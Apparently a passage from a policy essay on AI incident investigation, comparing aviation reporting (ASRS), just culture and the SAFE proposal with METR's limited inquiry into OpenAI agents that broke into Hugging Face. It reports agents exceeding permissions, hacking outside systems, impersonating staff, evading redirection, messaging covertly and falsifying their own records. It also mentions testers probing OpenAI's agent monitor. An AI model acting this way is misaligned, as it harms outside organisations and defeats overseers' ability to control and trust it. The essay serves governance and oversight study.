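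There is stronger evidence for investigating causes beyond the person at fault. At Tempe, a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the place where Herzberg crossed, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. A prosecutor building a case against Vasquez would have had little reason to investigate the brick pattern.

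Replacing Vasquez would not have solved Uber's problem either, because another driver in the same job might well have stopped watching the road too. The Board called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had driven the same route 73 times without a crash, and Uber rarely checked recordings from the camera facing its drivers.

### What "contributing factors" can hide

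Critics can accept most of this and still object to the language it produces. Indonesia's report on Lion Air, as quoted by World of Aviation, defined contributing factors as "actions, omissions, events, conditions", or combinations of them, that investigators could trace to the accident. Such a list can include both a worn part and an executive's decision without noting that the executive could have decided otherwise. The Indonesian statement that "assumptions were made about pilot response" does not identify who made them.

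Similarly, "inadequate safety culture" at Uber covers several specific choices. Someone decided to remove the second employee from the car, someone approved switching off Volvo's emergency braking, and managers who could have watched the driver recordings rarely did. The Board described these choices but did not name the people who made them. The only individual whose conduct it included in the probable cause was the driver, the lowest-ranking person involved. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable", but the Board has no mandate to determine who at Uber should have predicted it.

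The courts did not answer this question in the Tempe case, though defenders of the rule say that courts exist to do so. Prosecutors cleared the company before the safety findings came out, the family's claim ended in a settlement, and only the driver was convicted. This outcome fits the theory of the "moral crumple zone", in which blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human. Prosecutors later charged Cruise over the San Francisco crash, but for filing a false report, not for how its car behaved.

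That is a failure of the prosecution more than of the Board, and letting the Board assign blame would probably make things worse. With that power in place, Uber would have had good reason to send lawyers instead of engineers, and the public might never have learned about the one-second pause. A smaller change would be for prosecutors to wait for the Board's report before clearing a company, then gather their own evidence on the decisions it describes. But if companies came to expect charges after every critical report, they would be about as guarded with the Board's investigators as they are with the police.

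## Protecting those who report: near misses and confidential reporting

A fatal crash leaves wreckage and usually a police file, so investigators have evidence to examine even if nobody talks. A near miss may leave no evidence that anyone will look at. If a delivery robot brakes just short of a child, its software records a hard stop like thousands of others. The company learns from the incident only if somebody recognises how close the robot came and tells a person who can change the software.

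Near misses often have the same causes as accidents, and there are many more of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites an estimate that they can be 300 times as common as harmful events. Near misses are also easy to keep quiet. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a United Airlines flight had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United had shared what happened only within the company.

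Companies testing AI agents can keep quiet in the same way. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself told the government about the applications. Otherwise officials might have blamed careless applicants.

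### How pilots report to NASA

The best-known system for collecting reports of near misses is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which dates from April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, but NASA runs it, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. NASA doesn't license pilots or regulate airlines, so it has no power to punish the people who file reports.

Suppose a pilot drifts from her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. NASA then sends back the top strip of the form, which carries her name and a date stamp, and removes her details from its files. Once the analysts have coded the report for the database, NASA destroys the original. The analysts are mostly former pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or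 an airline.

NASA cannot fix reported hazards itself, but it can alert those who can. In 2023 it issued an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met standards, but that it would enlarge and move a painted X to keep crews from mistaking the pavement for a taxiway in bad weather. An inspector checking only for compliance would have had no reason to ask for that change. By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports.

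In return, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if it learns of her mistake from another source, such as a controller, though it can still find that she broke a rule. The returned strip proves that she reported in time. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that pilots often file to get this waiver, so the reports probably overrepresent mistakes that somebody else might have noticed.

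The protection has limits, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* also sets out for drone operators:

- **Accidents and crimes.** These lose both the waiver and confidentiality. If someone reports a hijacking or an accident, NASA passes the report to the relevant agency with the name attached.
- **Deliberate violations.** The waiver covers only inadvertent ones.
- **Incompetence.** The pilot can still face action if the event shows that she lacks the qualifications or skill to fly.
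- **Earlier violations.** The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- **Late reports.** She must file within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA's finding of a violation stays on a pilot's record even when the agency waives the penalty. Read literally, the five-year condition means that a pilot caught twice within five years gets no second waiver.

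### A slip, a shortcut and a deliberate violation

The waiver is one version of just culture, a rule that people are punished for recklessness and deliberate violations but not for ordinary errors. For example, a technician who checks the cameras on delivery robots before they go out would not be punished for overlooking a smudged lens, but would be punished for deliberately skipping the check.

If an employee types 0.6 instead of 0.9 into a calibration screen and a robot later fails to detect a bollard, she has made a slip. She meant to do the job properly, and punishing her would teach her colleagues to hide their own typing errors. The company would do better to make the screen reject implausible values.

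On another evening the robots are late, so she skips the low-light test, as she has done a dozen times without trouble. A risky shortcut like this is the hardest case to judge. Skipping the test is reckless if she knows that robots have recently failed it. But if her supervisor praises quick departures and everyone skips the test on busy nights, disciplining her would solve as little as replacing Uber's driver would have.

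Finally, suppose a robot fails the test, but she records a pass and sends it out. She has deliberately broken the rule and falsified a record that others rely on. Just culture does not protect her, even if the robot comes back undamaged.

American aviation rules differ in which conduct they exclude from protection. The ASRS waiver excludes anything deliberate, so it does not cover a knowing shortcut that breaks a regulation, even if the danger was slight. On 28 October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that shields safety information from public release when aviation groups share it voluntarily through a government-industry partnership. The order excludes reckless conduct, intentional falsification, possible crimes and substance abuse, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). Information about a deliberate but fairly safe shortcut might therefore still be shielded from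 release.

### SAFE, a proposal for AI agents

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of a similar system for AI agents, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia had launched the alliance of more than 120 organisations in July. Hugging Face helped to write the draft, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

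Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a proposal that would require members to report events such as an AI system getting into another organisation's systems without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses and keep the agent's prompts, reasoning traces, tool calls and credentials. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a deadline for telling customers.

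| Deadline | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, if security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Report progress on the fix |

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report an agent's attack on a real website even if the agent attacked because it mistook the site for a simulation. SAFE members would need to know only what the agent did, not whether it had deceived them, which can determine whether an event is reportable under California's law.

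SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and turn them into shared tests and security settings. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking network access by default and automatically stopping an agent when its permitted scope is unclear, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

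SAFE is less like ASRS than its supporters suggest when they cite ASRS as the model. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software surrounding an agent, which can see everything the agent does, is like a flight recorder. But flight recorders are used to investigate accidents, whereas ASRS collects people's own accounts and does not accept reports of accidents. More importantly, SAFE has no equivalent of the waiver. In its newsletter, the technology company TinyFish quotes a clause under which "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a company had kept for SAFE.

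SAFE remains a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, on 2 September. Early that month, its *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments, and the alliance does not appear to have adopted it since. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the incidents that prompted the draft, never joined the alliance. According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was worried about people turning openly available models into weapons and called for mandatory safety testing instead.

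### Seven choices in any reporting system

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. ASRS and the SAFE draft differ on most of them.

| Choice | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, to NASA | Member organisations, to SAFE |
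| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Safety | Mainly security |
| How close the event came to harm | Hazards and near misses, but no accidents | Actual breaches and some near misses |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, with a duty to report afterwards |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it removes the name | SAFE, and the public if the member publishes findings |
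| What happens next | Alerts, a public database and research | Shared tests, security settings and advice |

A reporting system's goal limits how it can be designed. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, and they suggest building a separate system for each. A pilot, for example, is unlikely to admit a mistake to an agency that can fine her. Regulators may also be reluctant to invite reports that make their own work look bad.

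Giving the reports to a neutral body is not enough. NASA also receives reports for a railway system modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS, and it runs another voluntary programme with the unions. AI companies have almost no unions, and they compete over the technical details that a useful report would contain.

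A pilot knows at once when she has had a near miss, and she has a licence to protect, so a waiver of licence penalties gives her a reason to report it. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is an engineer who notices something odd in the logs weeks later. She has no licence, so the waiver would not help her. She is more likely to fear losing her job, or to worry that her report will be used in a lawsuit against her employer.

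People outside AI companies also find problems. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) say that independent researchers lack legal protection, and that many keep flaws to themselves or tell only one of several affected developers. They want developers to adopt legal terms that protect good-faith research, and a central office to pass each report to every affected developer.

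### Should a company get immunity for reporting?

The argument for immunity is that companies act on legal advice, and lawyers will advise against writing a report that they think could be used as evidence against the company. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trying "safe harbors", which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly. It also notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. When the law doesn't require a report, offering protection may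 be the government's best way to get one.

The Trump administration has tried both threats and leniency. In October 2026 its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the software company Emergent's news page. In December the Justice Department said it would still investigate and prosecute AI misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The task force's advice also doesn't stop victims or states from suing, so a company's lawyers may not find it very reassuring.

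One argument against giving AI companies immunity is that they earn money from systems whose failures mostly hurt other people, whereas a pilot is usually on board the aircraft she endangers. Another is that companies could report selectively. The FAA can also learn of a pilot's mistake from controllers or radar, but an AI company often holds the only logs. It could gain immunity by reporting the faults that outsiders were about to discover and say nothing about the rest.

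The conditions of the ASRS waiver would not transfer easily. The waiver requires a violation to be inadvertent. Uber did not want its test car to kill anyone, but it chose to remove the second employee, so it is unclear whether its conduct would qualify. A company running thousands of agents would also struggle to meet the requirement of five years without a violation.

Companies have exploited gaps in reporting rules before. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their notification laws, and Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies did not disclose these thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

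A simple calculation shows what immunity can and cannot do. Suppose an incident would cost a company $2 million in fines and lawsuits if it reported it, and $10 million if it hid the incident and someone found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence costs an average of 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing. A government could change that in three ways:

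- Cut the cost of reporting to less than $1 million, by waiving fines for example.
- Raise the cost of getting caught to more than $20 million.
- Raise the chance of discovery to more than 20%, through inspections or protection for whistleblowers.

All three would leave a company better off reporting an incident than concealing it, but the waiver also makes incidents slightly less damaging to the company and so weakens its reason to prevent them. The other two make incidents more damaging to it. However, larger penalties for concealment would work badly if concealment were almost never discovered, which may be the case for near misses that only the company can see.

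Some organisations report incidents without any immunity. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they twice found their way back to the real one. According to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026), nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, but both organisations published detailed accounts. Neely thinks each did so partly because it knew the other would, but concedes that two reports are thin evidence. A company does not face that pressure when nobody outside it knows about a near miss.

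Immunity is therefore easiest to defend when it is narrow. A regulator could waive its own fines for a near miss that a company reports promptly and in full, since no victim would lose compensation. When somebody has been hurt, the company should still have to pay for the harm, because even the ASRS waiver covers only the FAA's penalties and does not apply to accidents. A company should lose its protection if it was reckless, falsified records or has missing logs. The condition on missing logs would be the hardest to enforce, because someone outside the company would need enough access to notice that they were missing.

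## Independence: who investigates and on what terms

In August 2026 three outside researchers were studying the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and one for Redwood Research. They had enough access to OpenAI's records to notice that some were missing. They called their investigation independent, but they worked in OpenAI's offices with evidence that OpenAI supplied, and the company could remove text from their report.

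A claim of independence is easier to check as six narrower questions:

1. Who decides which events and questions the investigation covers?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who controls access to the evidence?
4. Who can remove text from the report?
5. Who decides whether and when to publish?
6. Does the investigator need the subject's goodwill to get the next case?

An investigator can be free in one respect and constrained in another. Suppose the delivery robot company hires an engineer to investigate the cyclist's fall and promises to publish whatever she writes, but asks her only about the camera. She could write an honest report that never mentions the pressure to finish deliveries before dark. The law firm that investigated Cruise saw a lot of evidence, but Cruise was its client. Armed forces that investigate their own strikes control nearly everything on the list. The NTSB relies on manufacturers'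 engineers under its party system, but it does the analysis and writes the final report itself.

### Six days at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out their terms in unusual detail. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, they and the company agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how their reasoning developed, and whether they collaborated or hid what they were doing.

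Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already published. OpenAI added the other, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way, which pushed agents towards cheating. The question was reasonable, but it was the most likely to place part of the cause outside OpenAI, even though OpenAI had chosen to run the test.

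OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators had no remit to check the first claim. That period excluded the unauthorised messages that agents had exchanged during training since May, and the agents' deeper intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

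OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on site. They started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and had about 285 by the end of the visit. OpenAI had selected all of them. During another two-day visit in early August, the investigators tested how complete this set was. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those 15 to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

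OpenAI then invited the investigators back for two more days in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the earlier set. It had chosen the transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could understand. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them.

The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only in mid-August that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records, as shown in at least 96 transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, the report would have omitted this.

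OpenAI deserves credit for the return visits, but it also decided whether they would happen. On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if their report could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting the data would take substantial extra time. It provided a nearly complete set only after the checks showed how much was missing.

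### What the inquiry left out

The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into computer systems, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

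The investigators also could not run the research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed access to it, including to its own researchers. That may have been a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the prototype would attack again under slightly different conditions.

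Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, said the public deserved answers about these limits, among other things. He cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. The comparison is fair on scope. At Tempe, the NTSB examined Uber's decision to remove the second employee as well as the car's software. OpenAI itself answered the equivalent question of why its staff had not passed on early warnings about the agents.

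### Money, redactions and drafts

METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models to analyse the data and spent about $400,000 worth in six days. That is a lot for one inquiry but small compared with the $71 million in funding commitments that METR had raised in the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. METR could probably have managed without the credits, but it had no other way to get the transcripts.

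OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, which covered almost everything the investigators had learned. It had agreed at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The published report says at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. It notes that OpenAI cut details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Readers can see where some material was removed, but they have to rely on the investigators to judge whether it matters.

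From 1 to 24 August, OpenAI also commented on drafts of the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. OpenAI used their findings in its own report, but the investigators did not see that report beforehand and had no remit to confirm its claims.

### The next invitation

Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. In a footnote, they made the rare admission that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

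The admission is valuable, but it does not identify the judgment calls. Tone and emphasis seem more likely to have suffered than facts. For example, the investigators call OpenAI "very forthcoming" and the exercise "an excellent precedent" in their report, and a reader cannot know whether they would have written so warmly if they had no hope of being asked back.

Some critics concluded that the work was not independent at all, since OpenAI could edit the report and could invite nobody next time. The report gives the main counterargument, that outside researchers are very valuable early on, while the company is still working out what happened. The timeline supports this, since OpenAI was still collecting data when it learned from the investigators' checks that its selection of transcripts was too narrow. Researchers who arrived six months later with complete editorial freedom, but no power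 to demand records, might have learned much less.

Still, OpenAI could have given the investigators both early access and editorial freedom by letting them in on 29 July and limiting its redactions to security details and personal data. Under the terms it set, "outside review of OpenAI's evidence" describes the work better than "independent investigation of the incident".

### What METR had asked for

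METR had published its own proposal for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They would establish what the agents did and why, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause.

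| What METR proposed in July | What the investigators got in August |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
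| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also written that a narrower initial inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August work was an inquiry of that kind. A narrow inquiry is a good start if a full one follows, but otherwise the company has in effect chosen which questions outsiders get to answer.

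### The evidence an inquiry needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups, each of which needs different evidence. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent, so an investigator needs training details and a log of recent changes. Contextual factors are things the agent encountered while working, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. To find these, the investigator needs the user's prompts and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly, and they show up in the agent's written reasoning and its actions.

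The investigators at OpenAI had plenty of evidence about the agents' situation and reasoning but very little about training. They could explain what the agents were trying to achieve by attacking Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents willing to attack another company to achieve it. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might be why so many followed requests from agents they had never met, but checking this was outside the investigation's scope.

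Ezell and colleagues propose two levels of access. An incident report would give the exact version of the system, a description of its tools, and logs with sensitive material removed. The developer would keep the full logs, training details and change records, and share them with investigators on request. After a severe incident, the developer would also let investigators use the model, on the developer's premises if necessary. Investigators could then read what users had typed without publishing it. Developers might also keep logs longer when an agent does risky work, such as spending a user's money.

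The Hugging Face case suggests that investigators also need exact times for agents' actions and logs that agents cannot alter. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, so the investigators had to estimate when individual actions happened. OpenAI supplied exact times for just 20 actions as a check. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical security infrastructure.

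Some of the records were missing. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. The investigators attributed the gaps partly to resets of the agents' computing environments and partly to transcripts that stopped early for reasons they did not know. Their account does not show that OpenAI discarded any records.

Even complete logs are of little use if nobody can read them. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text a language model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. If each transcript had only one million tokens, the full set would contain nearly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read it.

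The investigators therefore handed most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious submission with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem. They found no sign that it was lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had been. An investigation board would face the same difficulty, though it could use models from a different company and compare the results.

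### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic's agents had also broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no findings from an inquiry into those incidents, although the list also omits the August report on OpenAI. That autumn METR published reviews of Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models. These reviews are not incident investigations, but they show how quickly terms can change.

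For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it entirely, but did neither. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

They agreed to that review before Anthropic announced a new policy on outside evaluators. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in mid-October the company gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems that an employee has. Such access could remove the main weakness of the early visits to OpenAI, which was that OpenAI picked the transcripts.

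Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A company that lets an outsider publish such a disagreement gives up some control, but it can still withdraw access later.

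OpenAI also let outsiders look at some of what the August inquiry had excluded. In October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to get around OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses.

### What Congress can find out

On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face break-in, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. Painter told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do.

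The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators therefore heard from METR about an incident it had been able to study only with OpenAI's permission.

Congress can obtain company records as well as invite people to testify, as a House committee did when it obtained Boeing's internal emails after the 737 MAX crashes. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls on the government to examine systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. A committee can investigate one scandal, but its priorities change with elections, and it has no permanent team of engineers to investigate the next incident.

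Courts can also force the release of documents. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the break-in. Liu reports that the group is not asking for damages but wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A lawsuit can uncover evidence about how the break-in happened, but only as far as the legal claim requires, and the company's lawyers will contest each request.

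### A public investigation board

Kahn wants a regulator that can investigate incidents and compel AI companies to hand over evidence, whereas CSET has proposed an independent agency. Unlike a regulator, a separate board such as the NTSB would not have to investigate its own decisions.

Such a board would do better than the August inquiry on all six questions. It would set its own scope, so it could examine training and ignored warnings as well as the agents' behaviour. It would be publicly funded and have a legal right to see records. It would decide what to publish, subject to rules on security and trade secrets. Its staff could criticise a company severely without losing the next investigation.

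A board could also compare companies. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily contributed models and non-public information to the report, so a company with more to hide could have declined to take part.

The objections are practical as well as political. Few people can interpret the behaviour of a thousand cooperating agents, and many of those people work for AI companies. A board would probably have to borrow engineers from the company it was investigating, as the NTSB does, or hire groups such as METR. Borrowed engineers would help with the technical work, but because they would know more than the board's own staff about what to look for, they could also steer the investigation away from it.

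Keeping sensitive records in one place also creates a target for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A board holding the logs and training details of several leading developers would attract more determined attackers.

Compulsory powers might make engineers more guarded, too. OpenAI's researchers talked to METR on short notice and collected extra data on request, and they might have done less for officials who could compel them. But the present system can also keep information from investigators, because a company that expects an embarrassing report can decline to invite anyone. Rules that keep a board's findings out of damages suits, as American law does for the NTSB's reports, would give engineers less reason to be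 guarded without letting the company choose its investigator.

Political opposition may be a larger obstacle. Kahn cites a French television report that the Trump administration was asking other G20 countries to support principles discouraging new AI regulators. A board that could investigate and recommend but not make rules would conflict less with that position, though it would still be a new federal body with power over AI companies.

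A board would also need a broader reporting duty than California's, covering serious breaches of an agent's limits even when nobody is hurt, because it cannot investigate incidents it never hears about.

Speed is a more manageable problem. Indonesia took almost a year to publish its report on the Lion Air crash, and an AI company may replace its models several times in such a period. A board can take that long if it can order the company at the start to keep its logs and a working copy of every model involved. OpenAI had already locked away its prototype by the time METR's investigators arrived, but a board with that power could require the company to make the prototype available for tests under secure conditions.

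## Learning: which practices are followed by fewer accidents

Learning from an incident requires explaining it and then changing something so that similar incidents become rarer or less severe. Researchers have looked for evidence of such learning in airlines, rocket launches, car recalls and hospitals, but several of their best-known results are weaker than they first appear.

### How to tell whether anyone has learned

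To measure learning, a researcher needs a count of similar incidents, a measure of exposure such as miles or departures, and some idea of what would have happened anyway. American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–1960 to 3.8 in 1981–1986, according to figures reproduced in *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002). Almost any safety rule the airline adopted in between would have seemed to work. A fair test compares companies that adopted the rule with companies that did not, or checks whether one company improved faster than the rest.

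Counts can also mislead when they don't account for exposure. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives a month of data from four airports with equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground. No aircraft collided, but they sometimes came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near collisions | Interactions between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
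|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions, but the rate at Memphis was more than three times as high. Georgetown states that near collisions were 31% more common at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but on these figures they were about 11% less common per interaction. Some airports had only five or six events, so chance could account for much of the difference.

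Another problem with near misses is that people choose whether to report them. Suppose staff at the delivery robot company witness 100 near misses a month and report 20 of them to the safety team. The company then improves the brakes and promises not to punish honest mistakes. Near misses fall to 80 a month, but staff now report 75% of them, so the team gets 60 reports, three times as many as before, even though the streets are safer.

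This happened nationally in 1984, when the Federal Aviation Administration introduced a computerised surveillance system and the number of incidents that airlines reported rose substantially. Haunschild and Sullivan therefore analysed incidents separately from accidents, which are hard to conceal. The robot company could likewise compare its near-miss reports with ambulance calls. If reports rise but injuries don't, staff are probably being more open, whereas if both rise, the robots have probably become more dangerous. An outsider could also search a random sample of logs for near misses and calculate what share of them staff had reported.

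Nor does carrying out a fix count as learning if the problem persists, as it did after Waymo's software update for stopped school buses.

### Airlines with varied accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines and the 1,346 accidents and incidents they had between 1983 and 1997 to find out whether an airline learns more from events with several different causes or from simple ones. In 1995, for example, a Delta flight attendant was badly hurt in turbulence solely because the attendant had not sat down. A 1997 Southwest accident had six causes, including birds in an engine, a badly handled rejected take-off and an evacuation that a flight attendant ordered without telling the captain.

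They sorted the causes into 23 categories and scored their variety with a standard index:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of causes in each category. An accident with one cause scores 0, and an accident with four different causes scores 1.39. The researchers averaged each airline's scores over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight, and compared them with its accident and incident rate in the current year. They also scored the variety of causes across all of an airline's events taken together.

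Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within events was associated with about 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, or roughly 22% of the average rate of 4.07. The same increase in variety across events was associated with about 1.66 fewer, or roughly 41%. However, small regional airlines pull that average up. The 12 largest carriers had only 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, and the study found no benefit from variety among them.

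An airline executive gave the researchers a plausible explanation. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the plane, and one of its maintenance crews had forgotten to refit covers on two engines. If the airline had looked at either accident alone, it could have blamed the pilot or the crew. Because the accidents were so different, managers looked for what linked them and found the company's pressure for on-time departures. Consistent with this explanation, airlines with varied accidents later had fewer pilot errors. Airlines that repeatedly had the same kind of trouble did not generally go on to have less of it, except among accidents with a single cause.

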